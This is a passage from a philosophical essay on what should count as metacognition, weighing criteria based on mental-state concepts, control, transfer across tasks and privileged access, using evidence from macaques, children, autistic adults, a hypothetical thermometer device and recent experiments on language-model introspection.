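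This is also why the criterion appeals to its defenders. Perner and Dienes, in *How to Assess Metacognition in Infants and Animals?*, complain that definitions based on monitoring and control lead to "pan-metacognition", on which almost all behaviour is metacognitive. They borrow an example from Carruthers, a cat that gauges whether it can jump across a gap. Brinck and Liljenfors (2013), in *Reply to Commentaries*, answer that the cat is processing information about the gap, not about its own cognition. On their view, metacognition is involved when an agent acts to improve its information and not simply to reach its goal. That excludes the cat but not a box that takes a second reading whenever the first is uncertain, whereas the strict criterion excludes both.

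### Whom else the criterion excludes

Children take several years to report their own ignorance reliably. *Metacognition of Ignorance*, a 2011 conference abstract, reports that children asked by an adult whether they know what is inside a box often answer with a guess, and that before the age of 4 or 6 they can't say whether they guessed or knew. Proust notes that such findings in three-year-olds convinced developmental psychologists that metacognition emerges at around five.

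A three-year-old who can't answer the question might have the thought "I don't know" without yet understanding the words, or she might be unaware that she doesn't know. The abstract mentions that much younger children behave differently when they don't know something, for example by looking for more information. This is some evidence for the first explanation but, as with the infants who asked for help, it doesn't show which explanation is right.

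The criterion may not exclude infants from the start, though. Carruthers and Williams think that infants attribute mental states to other people, using a few basic concepts including "think", "want" and "see". An infant with these concepts could in principle apply some of them to herself. However, Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, argue that someone could keep track of other people's beliefs, within limits, without representing them as beliefs. If infants do this, they don't yet have the concepts the strict criterion requires. Carruthers and Williams prefer the less demanding explanation of why monkeys opt out, so they need a reason not to prefer it here too.

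The criterion also excludes a lot of what adults do. Perner and Dienes point out that to predict whether a colleague will come to a meeting, a woman has to know whether he knows about it. To predict whether she will go herself, she only has to know that there is a meeting, and doesn't also need to think that she knows it. Similarly, a man can look up the time of a train because he doesn't know it, without thinking about his ignorance. Corrections that people make without noticing fail the criterion even more clearly. Carruthers and Williams accept this result and say that metacognition plays a far smaller part in adult thinking than people suppose.

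### The experiment with autistic adults

The experiment that found almost no correlation between opting out and reporting confidence also tested a prediction by Carruthers. He expected people who have difficulty representing mental states, such as some autistic people, to opt out sensibly but judge their own uncertainty less accurately.

Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues (2019), in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*, ran the experiment with 21 autistic and 22 non-autistic adults. The groups were similar in IQ, sex and age (37 on average). Participants took two tests of mindreading. In one, they looked at photographs of people's eyes and chose the word that best described what each person was thinking or feeling. In the other, they described silent clips of two triangles whose movements viewers tend to interpret in terms of beliefs,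 intentions and deception.

Everyone then did an opt-out task much like those researchers give monkeys. On each of 60 trials, a screen showed two lines or two patches of dots, with a red arrow beside them. Participants started with £2. They won 10 pence for clicking the longer line, or the patch with more dots, and lost 10 pence for clicking the other. Clicking the arrow cost nothing and brought up the next trial. Anyone who took longer than three seconds lost 30 pence.

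The explicit task came second, so that questions about confidence wouldn't influence how people opted out. Those who had judged lines now judged dots, and vice versa. This task had no arrow. After each choice, participants answered "Are you confident?" with yes or no. A "yes" won 10 pence if the choice was right and lost 10 pence if it was wrong, while a "no" left the balance unchanged.

The researchers scored opting out by comparing the pairs that a person judged with the pairs she declined. If the pairs she judged differed by 10 per cent on average and those she declined by only 1 per cent, she was declining the hard ones. For the explicit task, they used a measure called gamma. Suppose that someone's 60 answers fall into four groups:

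- a = 36 right and confident
- b = 10 wrong and confident
- c = 6 right and not confident
- d = 8 wrong and not confident

Gamma is (ad − bc)/(ad + bc), which here is (288 − 60)/(288 + 60), or about 0.66. It would be 1 if her confidence perfectly matched her accuracy and 0 if the two were unrelated.

| | Autistic adults | Neurotypical adults |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the eyes test | 67% | 76% |
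| Score on the triangles test | 45% | 65% |
| Opt-out task: correct judgements | 70% | 72% |
| Opt-out task: trials declined | 6% | 13% |
| Explicit task: correct judgements | 69% | 70% |
| Explicit task: "not confident" answers | 20% | 24% |

Both groups tended to decline the harder trials, and they did not differ significantly in how well they did so. They also judged the lines and dots about equally well, but the autistic group's confidence reports were less accurate than the neurotypical group's by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Across all participants, the correlation between the opt-out score and gamma was 0.12, not significantly different from zero. Mindreading scores accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in gamma and less than 1 per cent of the variation in opting out.

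### What Carruthers infers, and what he concedes

Carruthers thinks that people have one faculty for attributing mental states, which evolved for understanding others and which they also apply to themselves. One rival view is that people know their own minds through a separate faculty. Another is that people understand others by noticing their own mental states and then imagining themselves in the other person's position. Defenders of both rival views had predicted that autistic people would judge their own minds normally, so the result on the explicit task favours Carruthers's view.

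Explaining opting out as risk assessment also helps Carruthers defend the view that one faculty is used to know one's own mind and to read others'. Nicholson and colleagues say there is no evidence that macaques represent what other macaques know. If macaques opted out because they were aware of their own uncertainty, they would know their own minds without being able to read others', which is hard to reconcile with a single faculty. If they are only assessing risk, the difficulty disappears. Carruthers and Williams conclude that opt-out tasks don't test metacognition at all.

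The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems. With 43 participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the measured correlation of 0.12 runs from about −0.19 to 0.41, which includes the 0.38 correlation between mindreading and gamma. So the experiment doesn't clearly show that explicit confidence is more closely related to mindreading than to opting out.

Participants also opted out rarely, about four times each in the autistic group and eight in the neurotypical group, so each person's score depends on a handful of trials. The payoffs gave them little reason to opt out more often. If q is the probability of being right, answering earns 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 pence on average. Even a blind guess between two options, where q is 0.5, earns zero on average, the same as clicking on the arrow. Opting out therefore appealed only to people who disliked the risk of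 losing, and the scores may partly reflect how cautious people were. This fits the view that opting out is a decision about risk, but it also makes the scores a poor measure of how well people can detect their own uncertainty.

Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, provide better evidence. They tested 25 autistic and 25 neurotypical children and adolescents, replacing the opt-out task with a betting task like the one Kornell gave to macaques. The autistic group again did worse only on the explicit task, and the correlation between the two tasks was almost zero. They also tested directly whether the gap between the groups depended on the task. It did, though the result only just reached the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.05).

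They then tried to interfere with mindreading in neurotypical adults. While doing one of the two tasks, participants heard short spoken phrases and had to say which of two words, such as "uneasy" and "provoked", described the speaker's state of mind. This made their reports of confidence less accurate but had no significant effect on their bets. In another experiment, different participants reported their confidence while judging whether the speaker was male or female. Their reports were not significantly less accurate than those of people who did no second task, so the earlier loss of accuracy wasn't just due to doing two things at once.

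This suggests that reporting confidence and mindreading share some resource, but it may not be a faculty for detecting mental states. In the interfering task, participants chose between words for mental states, and the question "Are you confident?" also contains such a word. Perhaps the tasks interfered because both drew on people's grasp of this vocabulary. That would still fit the strict criterion, since the vocabulary expresses mental-state concepts, but it would be weaker evidence about how people find out that they are unsure.

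Carruthers and Williams concede that there could be a second, separate capacity that doesn't use mindreading, but they see little reason to believe in it. They add that anyone who does believe in it must give up the idea that monkeys' opting out is a first step towards human self-awareness.

However, some theorists already believed in two capacities for other reasons. Proust thinks that procedural and analytic metacognition evolved separately, and Brinck and Liljenfors describe two systems that in principle work independently in adults. These theorists should expect a low correlation between the tasks. Such a correlation wouldn't by itself show that only one capacity is metacognition, just as a low correlation between memory for faces and memory for telephone numbers wouldn't show that only one of them is memory. So the experiments support a division between the two capacities, but whether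 to call both metacognition still depends on the criterion.

### Whether exclusion is a defect

Carruthers and Williams also argue on evolutionary grounds that monkeys lack metacognition. Because people depend heavily on learning from others and negotiating with them, natural selection should have made metacognition fast, reliable and sophisticated if our ancestors could already monitor their own thinking. But people's judgements about their own thinking are only weakly accurate. The ability develops late in childhood, varies between cultures, and seems to depend on teaching and on strategies that individuals work out for themselves. Mindreading, by contrast, appears in infancy and seems to be universal. Carruthers and Williams take this to suggest that metacognition is mindreading applied to oneself and that monkeys never had it. On this view, a criterion that excludes monkeys is not too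 exclusive, because monkeys do lack metacognition.

But this evidence mostly concerns explicit judgements. If infants who ask for help at 20 months are monitoring their memory, then metacognition doesn't develop late. If the brain's weighting of sight and touch counts as metacognition, then some metacognition is very accurate. Carruthers and Williams would say that neither counts, but that is the point in dispute. So the argument gives little independent support to a criterion that excludes such cases.

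Carruthers and Williams consider a comparison with numbers. Many animals can represent roughly how many things there are, but only humans do exact arithmetic, which they learn slowly and only with teaching. So a skill that humans acquire late and with effort can exist alongside an old capacity that we share with other animals. Carruthers and Williams reply that exact arithmetic is only a few thousand years old, so selection has had little time to improve the older capacity, whereas humans have always had to learn and negotiate.

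That reply assumes that human learning and negotiation would have benefited from better metacognition of the kind monkeys might have. But perhaps rough signals of uncertainty were good enough, and the harder problem was putting them into words for other people. We would expect the variation between cultures and the dependence on teaching if explicit metacognition were, like arithmetic, a cultural addition to an older capacity. The argument also depends on infants having a rich form of mindreading, which Butterfill and Apperly's proposal puts in doubt.

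Carruthers and Williams can also appeal to the usual definition of metacognition in human psychology as "thinking about thinking". Nicholson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that cognitive and developmental psychologists have always defined it this way. But the review *Metacognition in psychology* finds inconsistencies and disagreements across fields and recommends treating metacognition as a broad umbrella concept. It also recommends that researchers state which approach they are using, which is probably the more important advice here. A researcher who says she is studying concept-based self-knowledge has good reason to exclude monkeys, at least for now, but her definition gives her no reason to deny that they monitor themselves in other ways.

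### What the concepts add

Langland-Hassan proposes a rule for inferring one's own ignorance from the difficulty of a question. The rule would make the strict criterion compatible with the animal experiments, since monkeys would judge the difficulty without making the inference. He rejects Perner's comparison between a difficult trial and a hot room, because judgements of difficulty are closely connected to our understanding of ourselves as thinkers who can be wrong. But the rule only works for difficulty that the person finds in trying to answer. A chess problem that most people find hard doesn't give a grandmaster a reason to conclude that she can't solve it.

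Proust considers self-knowledge based on rules like this "very shallow" and purely verbal. Langland-Hassan agrees that it is shallow in a way, but asks whether self-awareness gets much deeper, and what someone with mental-state concepts can do that a monkey with a good sense of difficulty can't. Proust suggests that such a person can refrain from acting on impulse and can reject what doesn't fit her values. Langland-Hassan thinks that neither ability requires thoughts about one's own mind, because a strong enough competing desire can stop an impulsive act, and evidence for one claim can displace another claim. He would like a nonverbal test of concept-based self-knowledge, but there don't seem to be any.

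Perner and Dienes raise a similar problem when they ask how it would also help chimpanzees and young children "to know that they do not know". If it would not help them, the strict criterion cannot be accused of ignoring the animals' behaviour, but it picks out a capacity that makes no difference to behaviour.

Mental-state concepts plausibly help people plan for errors they aren't making yet. A man who knows that he tends to forget things can write a shopping list while he still remembers everything on it, when no feeling of uncertainty or difficulty would prompt him to. He could simply have learned that shopping goes better with a list. But if he also asks a friend to remind him about a birthday and distrusts his memory of an old argument, a general belief about his memory explains all of this better than a separate habit for each case. It might be possible to test for this flexibility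 without language, although it would be hard to rule out several learned habits.

### Producing the word and having the concept

The strict criterion excludes simple devices only if it requires more than producing the right words. A box with a printer can print "I am uncertain", but it doesn't have the concept of uncertainty, because it would work in exactly the same way if it printed "beep".

Having the concept also requires drawing the right inferences, such as that someone who is uncertain may still be right, or that more evidence may help. It also requires being able to use the concept in new combinations and apply it to others. Someone who can think "I am uncertain whether it is raining" should also be able to think "she is uncertain whether the shop is open". An engineer could program a few of these inferences into the box, but not the open-ended ability to make new ones.

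Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are a much harder case. They learn to predict text from large amounts of human writing, and they use mental vocabulary fluently. A current model can explain why nobody can know something false, or say where a character in a story will look for her keys if her brother has moved them without telling her. If having a concept only required drawing inferences with it and combining it with other concepts, it would be hard to deny that models have concepts of mental states, at least as they apply to other people.

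The criterion also requires a model to apply these concepts to itself, and its words are poor evidence that it does. People often write "I'm not sure" in response to hard questions, so a model could learn to produce these words after questions that people find hard. But different questions can be hard for a model. Earlier language models, for instance, often miscounted the letters in a word, which is easy for a literate child, because they processed text in chunks that were usually longer than a letter. If such a model expressed doubt about obscure history but not about counting letters, it would be describing a typical person's abilities rather than its own.

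Matching a model's own accuracy would be better evidence, but it wouldn't show what the model's words are about. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so it has something like the box's 75 per cent. (This isn't the probability that an answer is correct, since a model may divide its probability among several ways of giving the same answer.) Suppose an engineer connects the thermometer device to a language model, which receives the figure 0.75 and writes "I am uncertain whether the room is warmer than 20 degrees". The combined system has a state of uncertainty and a part that can reason about uncertainty, and its sentence depends on the state. But in writing that sentence, it seems no more self-aware than a person who reads the figure on the box and says "it is uncertain". The model could have written "it" instead of "I" without changing how the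 rest of the system worked.

Carruthers can't easily defend the strict criterion by saying that the model only interprets a number, whereas a person knows directly that she is unsure. He thinks that people also understand their own minds by interpreting themselves, with some extra evidence such as inner speech. According to Carruthers and Williams, someone who opts out and later explains that she was unsure is correct, but she may have worked this out afterwards, as an observer would. Brinck and Liljenfors likewise doubt that verbal reports reliably measure metacognition, because several studies have found that people's reports about their own mental processes are unreliable. If interpretation is good enough for people, a model shouldn't be excluded for interpreting its own output.

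The strict criterion isn't too inclusive in the sense of premise 1 even if language models satisfy it, because a language model isn't a simple device. It may contain billions of adjustable numbers, and it isn't obviously absurd to wonder whether it has some minimal self-awareness. So the criterion is both too inclusive and too exclusive only if models have the concepts but aren't self-aware, and both claims are controversial. Still, the criterion might grant metacognition to a program trained entirely on language while denying it to a macaque, which would be awkward.

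Someone who finds this unacceptable could also require that a model's use of "I am uncertain" depend on its own uncertainty in the right way, and researchers have begun to test whether models' reports about themselves do so. But the criterion would then rest largely on that dependence, and macaques already show something like it without using the word "uncertain".

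## Requiring control, transfer across tasks or privileged access

A criterion that demands mental-state concepts excludes macaques and the corrections that people make without noticing. Other criteria drop that demand and instead require that a system's self-estimate control the system's processing, carry over to new tasks, or give the system privileged access, which means knowing itself better than an outsider could.

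### Control

A restricted criterion could count an estimate of uncertainty as metacognition only if it changes the system's own processing. This would exclude a gauge that only displays its margin of error. The thermometer device would still pass, because its estimate determines whether it answers. The version that measures its own sensors also gives less weight to a faulty sensor.

An engineer can also let the box take a second reading, which addresses the objection a critic could raise that withholding an answer changes only the box's output. In the original case, the box has a 75 per cent chance of being right, so answering earns 0 points on average and passing earns 0.2. If the room's temperature stays the same and the box reads both thermometers again, the variance of its estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

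The box can work out in advance what this is worth. After the second look, it would be sure enough to answer about 58 per cent of the time. It would be right in about 92 per cent of those cases, which earns about 0.7 points per answer, and it would pass in the rest. The expected score is:

- 0.58 × 0.7 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.49

So a second reading is worth taking if the penalty for it is less than 0.29 points. When the first estimate is far from 20 degrees, another reading would almost never change the answer, so the box answers at once. The number of readings it takes therefore depends on how uncertain its answer is.

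Language models also adjust their decisions, at least to risk. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium simple choices to make, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. Some prompts said that one of the two answers carried a high risk. To measure the effect, they used signal detection theory, which separates how well a subject can tell two things apart from how willing it is to give each answer. If H is the proportion of positive sentences that a model calls positive, and F is the proportion of negative sentences that it calls positive, then:

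- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A model with H = 84 per cent and F = 16 per cent has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If a warning about the answer "positive" lowers H to 50 per cent and F to 2.3 per cent, d′ is still about 2 but c rises to 1. The model distinguishes the sentences as well as before but requires more evidence to answer "positive".

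GPT-5's criterion moved in the cautious direction on all three tasks, to below −0.6 or above 0.6 depending on which answer was risky. The other two models' criteria moved in most cases. However, a criterion can move without any self-estimate, because a system needs only a rule that compares the evidence with a cut-off and a way to shift the cut-off. Servajean and Servajean make no claim about whether the models genuinely monitor themselves.

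A stricter version of the criterion requires flexible control, meaning that the system can use the same estimate in different ways as its goals change. Shea and colleagues describe a similar ability in humans. A person who notices that she is unsure can work out whether to try harder, start again or rely on someone else, and she can discuss the choice with others. They think the animal experiments don't show this ability, because even in the most convincing ones, an internal signal of high confidence might automatically trigger the search for a reward, without the animal having to learn what the signal means.

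The box has some flexibility too. If the designer changes the penalty for errors or for taking a second look, the box immediately chooses differently among answering, passing and looking again. A defender of the criterion could say that the designer listed these options in advance, whereas a person can think of new ones. Requiring the ability to think of new options would exclude the box, but it might also exclude monkeys, and it would almost certainly exclude the caution that people show after errors they haven't noticed.

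Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition*, describe an experiment in which magnetic stimulation towards the back of the prefrontal cortex lowered people's confidence overall, while stimulation further forward changed how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They suggest that processes towards the back may estimate uncertainty without awareness, and that those towards the front turn the estimate into confidence that people can report and use more flexibly. If so, a criterion requiring flexible control separates two stages of human self-monitoring. That is a reason to distinguish the stages, but someone could still call the earlier one metacognition.

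### Transfer across tasks

Experimenters use transfer across tasks to check whether monkeys have merely learned to avoid particular stimuli, but transfer could also serve as the criterion for metacognition. A system would then be metacognitive only if its confidence carried over to new tasks, so a device that lights its lamp within a fixed band of temperatures would fail.

The thermometer device meets the transfer requirement if it has other sensors. Suppose it also has two microphones and must decide whether a sound is louder than 60 decibels. It measures the microphones' errors as it did the thermometers', calculates the probability that its answer is right, and answers if that probability is above 0.8. Nobody has to teach it which sounds are difficult. A probability of 0.75 means the same thing for sounds as for temperatures, so one threshold works for both tasks if the payoffs are the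 same.

This requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers with a probability of 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time. If the box overestimates the accuracy of its microphones, it will answer too often when it judges sounds. It can correct this by recording its results and adjusting its probabilities to match, which takes a few counters and some division.

Human confidence also seems to have a common scale, at least in part. According to Friedemann and colleagues, people can accurately compare their confidence in a judgement about a sound with their confidence in one about an image. If a person's confidence is a good guide to their accuracy with one sense, it tends to be a good guide with others too. In rats trained to judge both smells and sounds, some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, encoded confidence in the same way for both senses.

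Other evidence suggests separate skills. In a study that Friedemann and colleagues describe, patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, were worse than healthy people at judging their own perception but no worse at judging their own memory. Brain damage can also impair predicting future success without impairing the assessment of a past answer, or the reverse. Patients with damage to the middle of the prefrontal cortex were bad at predicting whether they would recognise a word that completed a sentence, but they judged the words they had recalled as accurately as other people did. Patients with damage to the side of the prefrontal cortex showed the reverse pattern in a test of memory for faces. Friedemann and colleagues report a proposal that people have both general and specialised abilities, though researchers have yet to fully replicate the suggested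 divisions of labour.

These findings concern two different questions, because a person might express confidence in one currency across all tasks and still estimate it better in some than in others, just as someone can price both houses and paintings in pounds but know much more about houses. A criterion that requires only the common currency includes the box. If it also requires equal skill, it excludes the patients with anterior damage, although they judge their memories as well as other people do. It would be odd to say that a patient's confidence in her memory stopped being metacognition when her judgements of perception got worse.

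Servajean and Servajean also tested how well language models' confidence carries over from one task to another. After each choice, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5. These ratings are tricky to compare across tasks, because it is easier to tell right answers from wrong ones when the task is easy. So they used a measure called meta-d′, the sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. If a model has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, its efficiency is 1.4/2 = 0.7, so its ratings use only some of the information behind its choices.

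The models' efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, it did not differ significantly between judging whether a sentence was positive, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. Mistral's efficiency was higher when judging whether a sentence was positive than on the other two tasks, by 0.13 and 0.20. So two of the models transferred their confidence between tasks about as well as the criterion could require. But all three tasks involved classifying sentences, and transfer to a very different task might be harder.

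A transfer criterion doesn't rule out infants or animals from the start, and Kornell's macaques carried their betting over from perceptual tasks to a memory task. But it may exclude narrow forms of self-monitoring. If a typist slows down because her brain has detected a slip, the same process may not help her notice mistakes in arithmetic. Yet it detects her own errors, perhaps more reliably than the thermometer device with microphones does.

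### Language models that report their own temperature

Privileged access seems closer to what makes self-knowledge special. Hampton looked for it in monkeys, but much of the recent debate about this criterion concerns language models, whose builders can record everything that happens inside them and compare it with the models' self-reports.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a definition of introspection that does not require privileged access. They count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call this definition lightweight. It resembles the liberal one that François Kammerer and Keith Frankish devised to cover animals and machines as well as people.

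The definition excludes reports that only imitate human ones. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. They conclude that the description most likely came from human accounts of writing in the training data, not from the process that produced the poem.

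Their positive example involves temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program that picks each word favours words the model scores highly. A word with score s gets a probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. With only two candidates whose scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one has a probability of about 98 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and 79 per cent at 1.5. Higher temperatures therefore produce more surprising text.

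In late 2024, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, called this simple and factual, and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love, noted the strange imagery, and answered "high". The model was not always right, but in these cases the temperature affected the answer through the sentence. Comșa and Shanahan consider this a minimal example of introspection, presumably without conscious experience.

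Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the definition includes too much. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. If he then says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his fever caused it, but anyone else in the room could have found out the same way. Song and colleagues think introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

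In June 2025, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2, and then judged their own temperature. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. Each model then judged the temperature of sentences by the other models as well as its own, and did no better on its own.

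This is good evidence that these models were judging the style of a sentence and not the temperature setting that produced it. It's weaker evidence about privileged access, because the models did no better than chance even when they judged themselves, and comparing two observers who are both guessing can't show much about what either could detect. Temperature is also a poor test of introspection, because it acts after the model has calculated its scores, so the model can get information about it only from the words that the program picks. A fairer test would have models report on something that happens inside them.

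### Newer tests of privileged access

One such test checks whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, but Comșa and Shanahan point out that the effect was small and held only for short tasks.

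Tests from 2026 give conflicting results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models with about eight billion parameters each learned to predict how they and each other would respond to changes in a prompt. Neither had any advantage in predicting itself. But in an experiment in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's own explanation of its answer made its later behaviour easier to predict than did an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer. This held even when the other model was more capable.

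The explanations might have helped because a model knows its own reasons. But two models can also reach the same answer in different ways, and each may produce explanations that match its own way of answering. An explanation could therefore carry information about the model without the model having examined itself, much as an accent can reveal where a speaker grew up.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of three models as they processed factual and mathematical questions. Each probe used one model's activity to predict whether that model, or another one, would answer correctly. Across all the questions together, a model's own activity generally predicted its success no better than another model's did. But the models were right or wrong together on about 75 to 80 per cent of questions, so one model's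 difficulties were a good guide to another's.

On questions that only one of a pair of models answered correctly, a model's own activity did predict its success better, by about 5 per cent for factual questions. There was no such advantage for mathematics. This fits the idea that models differ in which facts they can retrieve, while the difficulty of a calculation is much the same for all of them. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when reporting its confidence.

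Another method is to change a model's internal activity directly and ask it whether it notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers at Anthropic added a pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, while one of the company's Claude models was processing a prompt. They had told the model that they might inject a "thought". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, released in 2025, detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when the injection was at the right strength and in the right place. An outsider who saw only the prompt couldn't have known about the injection, so this is a clear case of privileged access.

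Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and doesn't count privileged access alone as introspection. The model must also represent the state as its own, for example as a thought about love, and not merely be more likely to say "love". Asking the model whether it notices anything unusual is meant to provide indirect evidence of this, since being more likely to say one word shouldn't lead directly to the answer "yes".

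But a model might say "yes" because something seems odd, without recognising where the oddity comes from. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without altering its internal activity. Two of the tested models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, had roughly reproduced Claude's pattern of detecting injections with few false alarms. Both often described the obsessive prompt as an injection, and even when given the option of attributing the oddity to the prompt, they couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

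Singh and colleagues conclude only that detecting injections doesn't establish introspection, not that the models lack it. A person who feels dizzy can know that something is wrong without knowing whether the cause is her ears or her blood pressure, so failing to identify the source of a disturbance doesn't prove that she lacks access to her own state.

Privileged access can also be combined with control. In decoded neurofeedback, people lie in a scanner and try to enlarge a circle on a screen, without knowing that its size depends on a particular pattern in their brain activity. They gradually learn to produce the pattern. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to four language models. Each model had to repeat the same sentence 50 times. After each repetition, it received a score based on its internal activity, such as whether that activity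 resembled the activity produced by positive sentences. Because the words never changed, a model could raise its score only by changing its internal activity.

The effects were small and inconsistent. On one set of sentences, the measured activity drifted in the positive direction whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. So the models didn't have reliable control over their internal states, but the comparison with people is imperfect because a person's brain changes as she practises, whereas the connections inside the models stayed the same throughout a session. The human experiments also show that people can learn to control an internal state without knowing what it is, so the same person can meet a criterion that requires control and fail one that requires self-knowledge.

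The most positive recent result concerns preferences. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and a little about its price. The model never saw these preference weights and had to learn them from the correct choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to state the weights.

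Partway through training, the model chose well, but the weights it stated matched its choices poorly, with a correlation of about 0.25. After further training on choices alone, the correlation rose to 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues then examined which parts of the model contributed to choosing and which to stating. The two tasks shared more parts in models whose statements were accurate (a similarity score of 0.34) than in the others (0.08). This suggests that the accurate statements came from the same stored information as the choices.

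It's not obvious, though, that the model was reporting on itself. It had learned what Gregor Samsa wants, and someone who has watched a friend shop for years can also say what that friend cares about. The report is about the model's own mind only if the weights count as the model's preferences, and they are arguably part of its picture of Gregor instead.

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, many of them small, so they don't settle what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, which seems right.

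### Whom privileged access includes and excludes

The thermometer device has privileged access in at least one sense, because it has a number that an outsider lacks. In the case of the loose wire, it calculated an 86 per cent chance that its answer was right. An outsider who saw the latest readings but knew only the original error variances would have calculated 75 per cent, which is a worse estimate.

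A defender of the criterion could reply that the outsider should have the same evidence as the box. If she sees all the earlier readings, she can calculate the same variances and reach 86 per cent too. But the criterion then depends on how much the outsider sees. If she sees everything inside the system, she can in principle match any machine, and a scientist with a perfect record of someone's brain activity could perhaps match a person. If she sees less, any system with an internal register hidden from her will have information she lacks.

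Song and colleagues avoid the first problem by considering how much computation the outsider needs. A person can tell at once that she has forgotten a name, while a scientist would need a scanner and a great deal of computing to find out. But the box still meets this criterion, because it only has to look up a stored number, while the outsider has to repeat the calculation. Song and colleagues recognise a similar case, in which a model has a quick way to find the value of one of its own artificial neurons, and suggest excluding internal states that are "too low level". That seems sensible, but the criterion then has to specify which states are at the right level. The obvious answer is mental states, which brings back the question of what makes a state mental.

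Shea and colleagues' account of cooperation shows how little privileged access needs to involve. It starts from the fact that one person's automatic learning processes can use signals in her own brain but not those in anyone else's. So people who make a perceptual judgement together do better if they tell each other how confident they are. Two thermometer devices in the same room would also do better if each sent the other its variance along with its estimate. In both cases, the access is privileged simply because each system is wired to its own internal signals and not to the other's.

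Singh and colleagues agree that privileged access isn't sufficient for introspection in a strong sense. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of a model's internal activity exceeds a threshold. The rule could be very accurate without representing the activity as activity. They compare what it lacks to reflection in programming, which lets a program get descriptions of its own values and act on those descriptions, as well as use the values. But many ordinary programming languages have this feature, and a short script can list its own variables and change them. If reflection of this kind were enough, a very simple program would be introspective.

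Requiring privileged access also excludes a lot of human self-knowledge. Shea and colleagues distinguish theories on which confidence draws directly on the information behind a decision from theories on which people infer how confident to be. For example, someone may learn that she answers slowly when the evidence conflicts, and so feel less sure after a slow answer. A friend who timed her answers could draw the same conclusion, so her access isn't privileged. People also judge their memories partly by how familiar a question seems.

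Inference from cues doesn't always remove privileged access, since only the person herself may be able to tell that a question feels familiar. But the more her cues are visible to others, the less her judgement meets the criterion, even if it is accurate and guides what she does next. Corrections that a typist makes without noticing meet it poorly. Someone reading over her shoulder can see a misspelled word at least as easily as her brain can detect it, so her brain may have no advantage in reliability.

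The result also depends on who the outsider is. If everyone in a class finds the same questions hard, a student's classmates can predict her mistakes almost as well as she can, for the same reason that one language model's activity predicted another's success. If she moves to a school where the other students know different things, her new classmates will predict her mistakes less well, so she will gain an advantage over them even though her access to her own mind hasn't changed.

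A defender could instead require only that a creature sometimes know itself better than a typical outsider does. People and macaques would easily pass, since an observer often can't tell which pictures a monkey has forgotten. But the thermometer device would also pass whenever a wire works loose.

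## Combining several criteria

None of the criteria so far both excludes the thermometer device and includes infants, macaques and the adult who slows down after an error she hasn't noticed. But they fail in different ways. The device easily meets criteria that require control or transfer, but cannot meet one that requires mental-state concepts. So perhaps several conditions together, rather than a single one, could exclude the device and still include the others.

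### All of them, any of them, or enough of them

The simplest way to combine criteria is to require a system to meet all of them. Adding a criterion can then only exclude more systems. For example, if requiring mental-state concepts excludes macaques, they stay excluded whatever other criteria are added.

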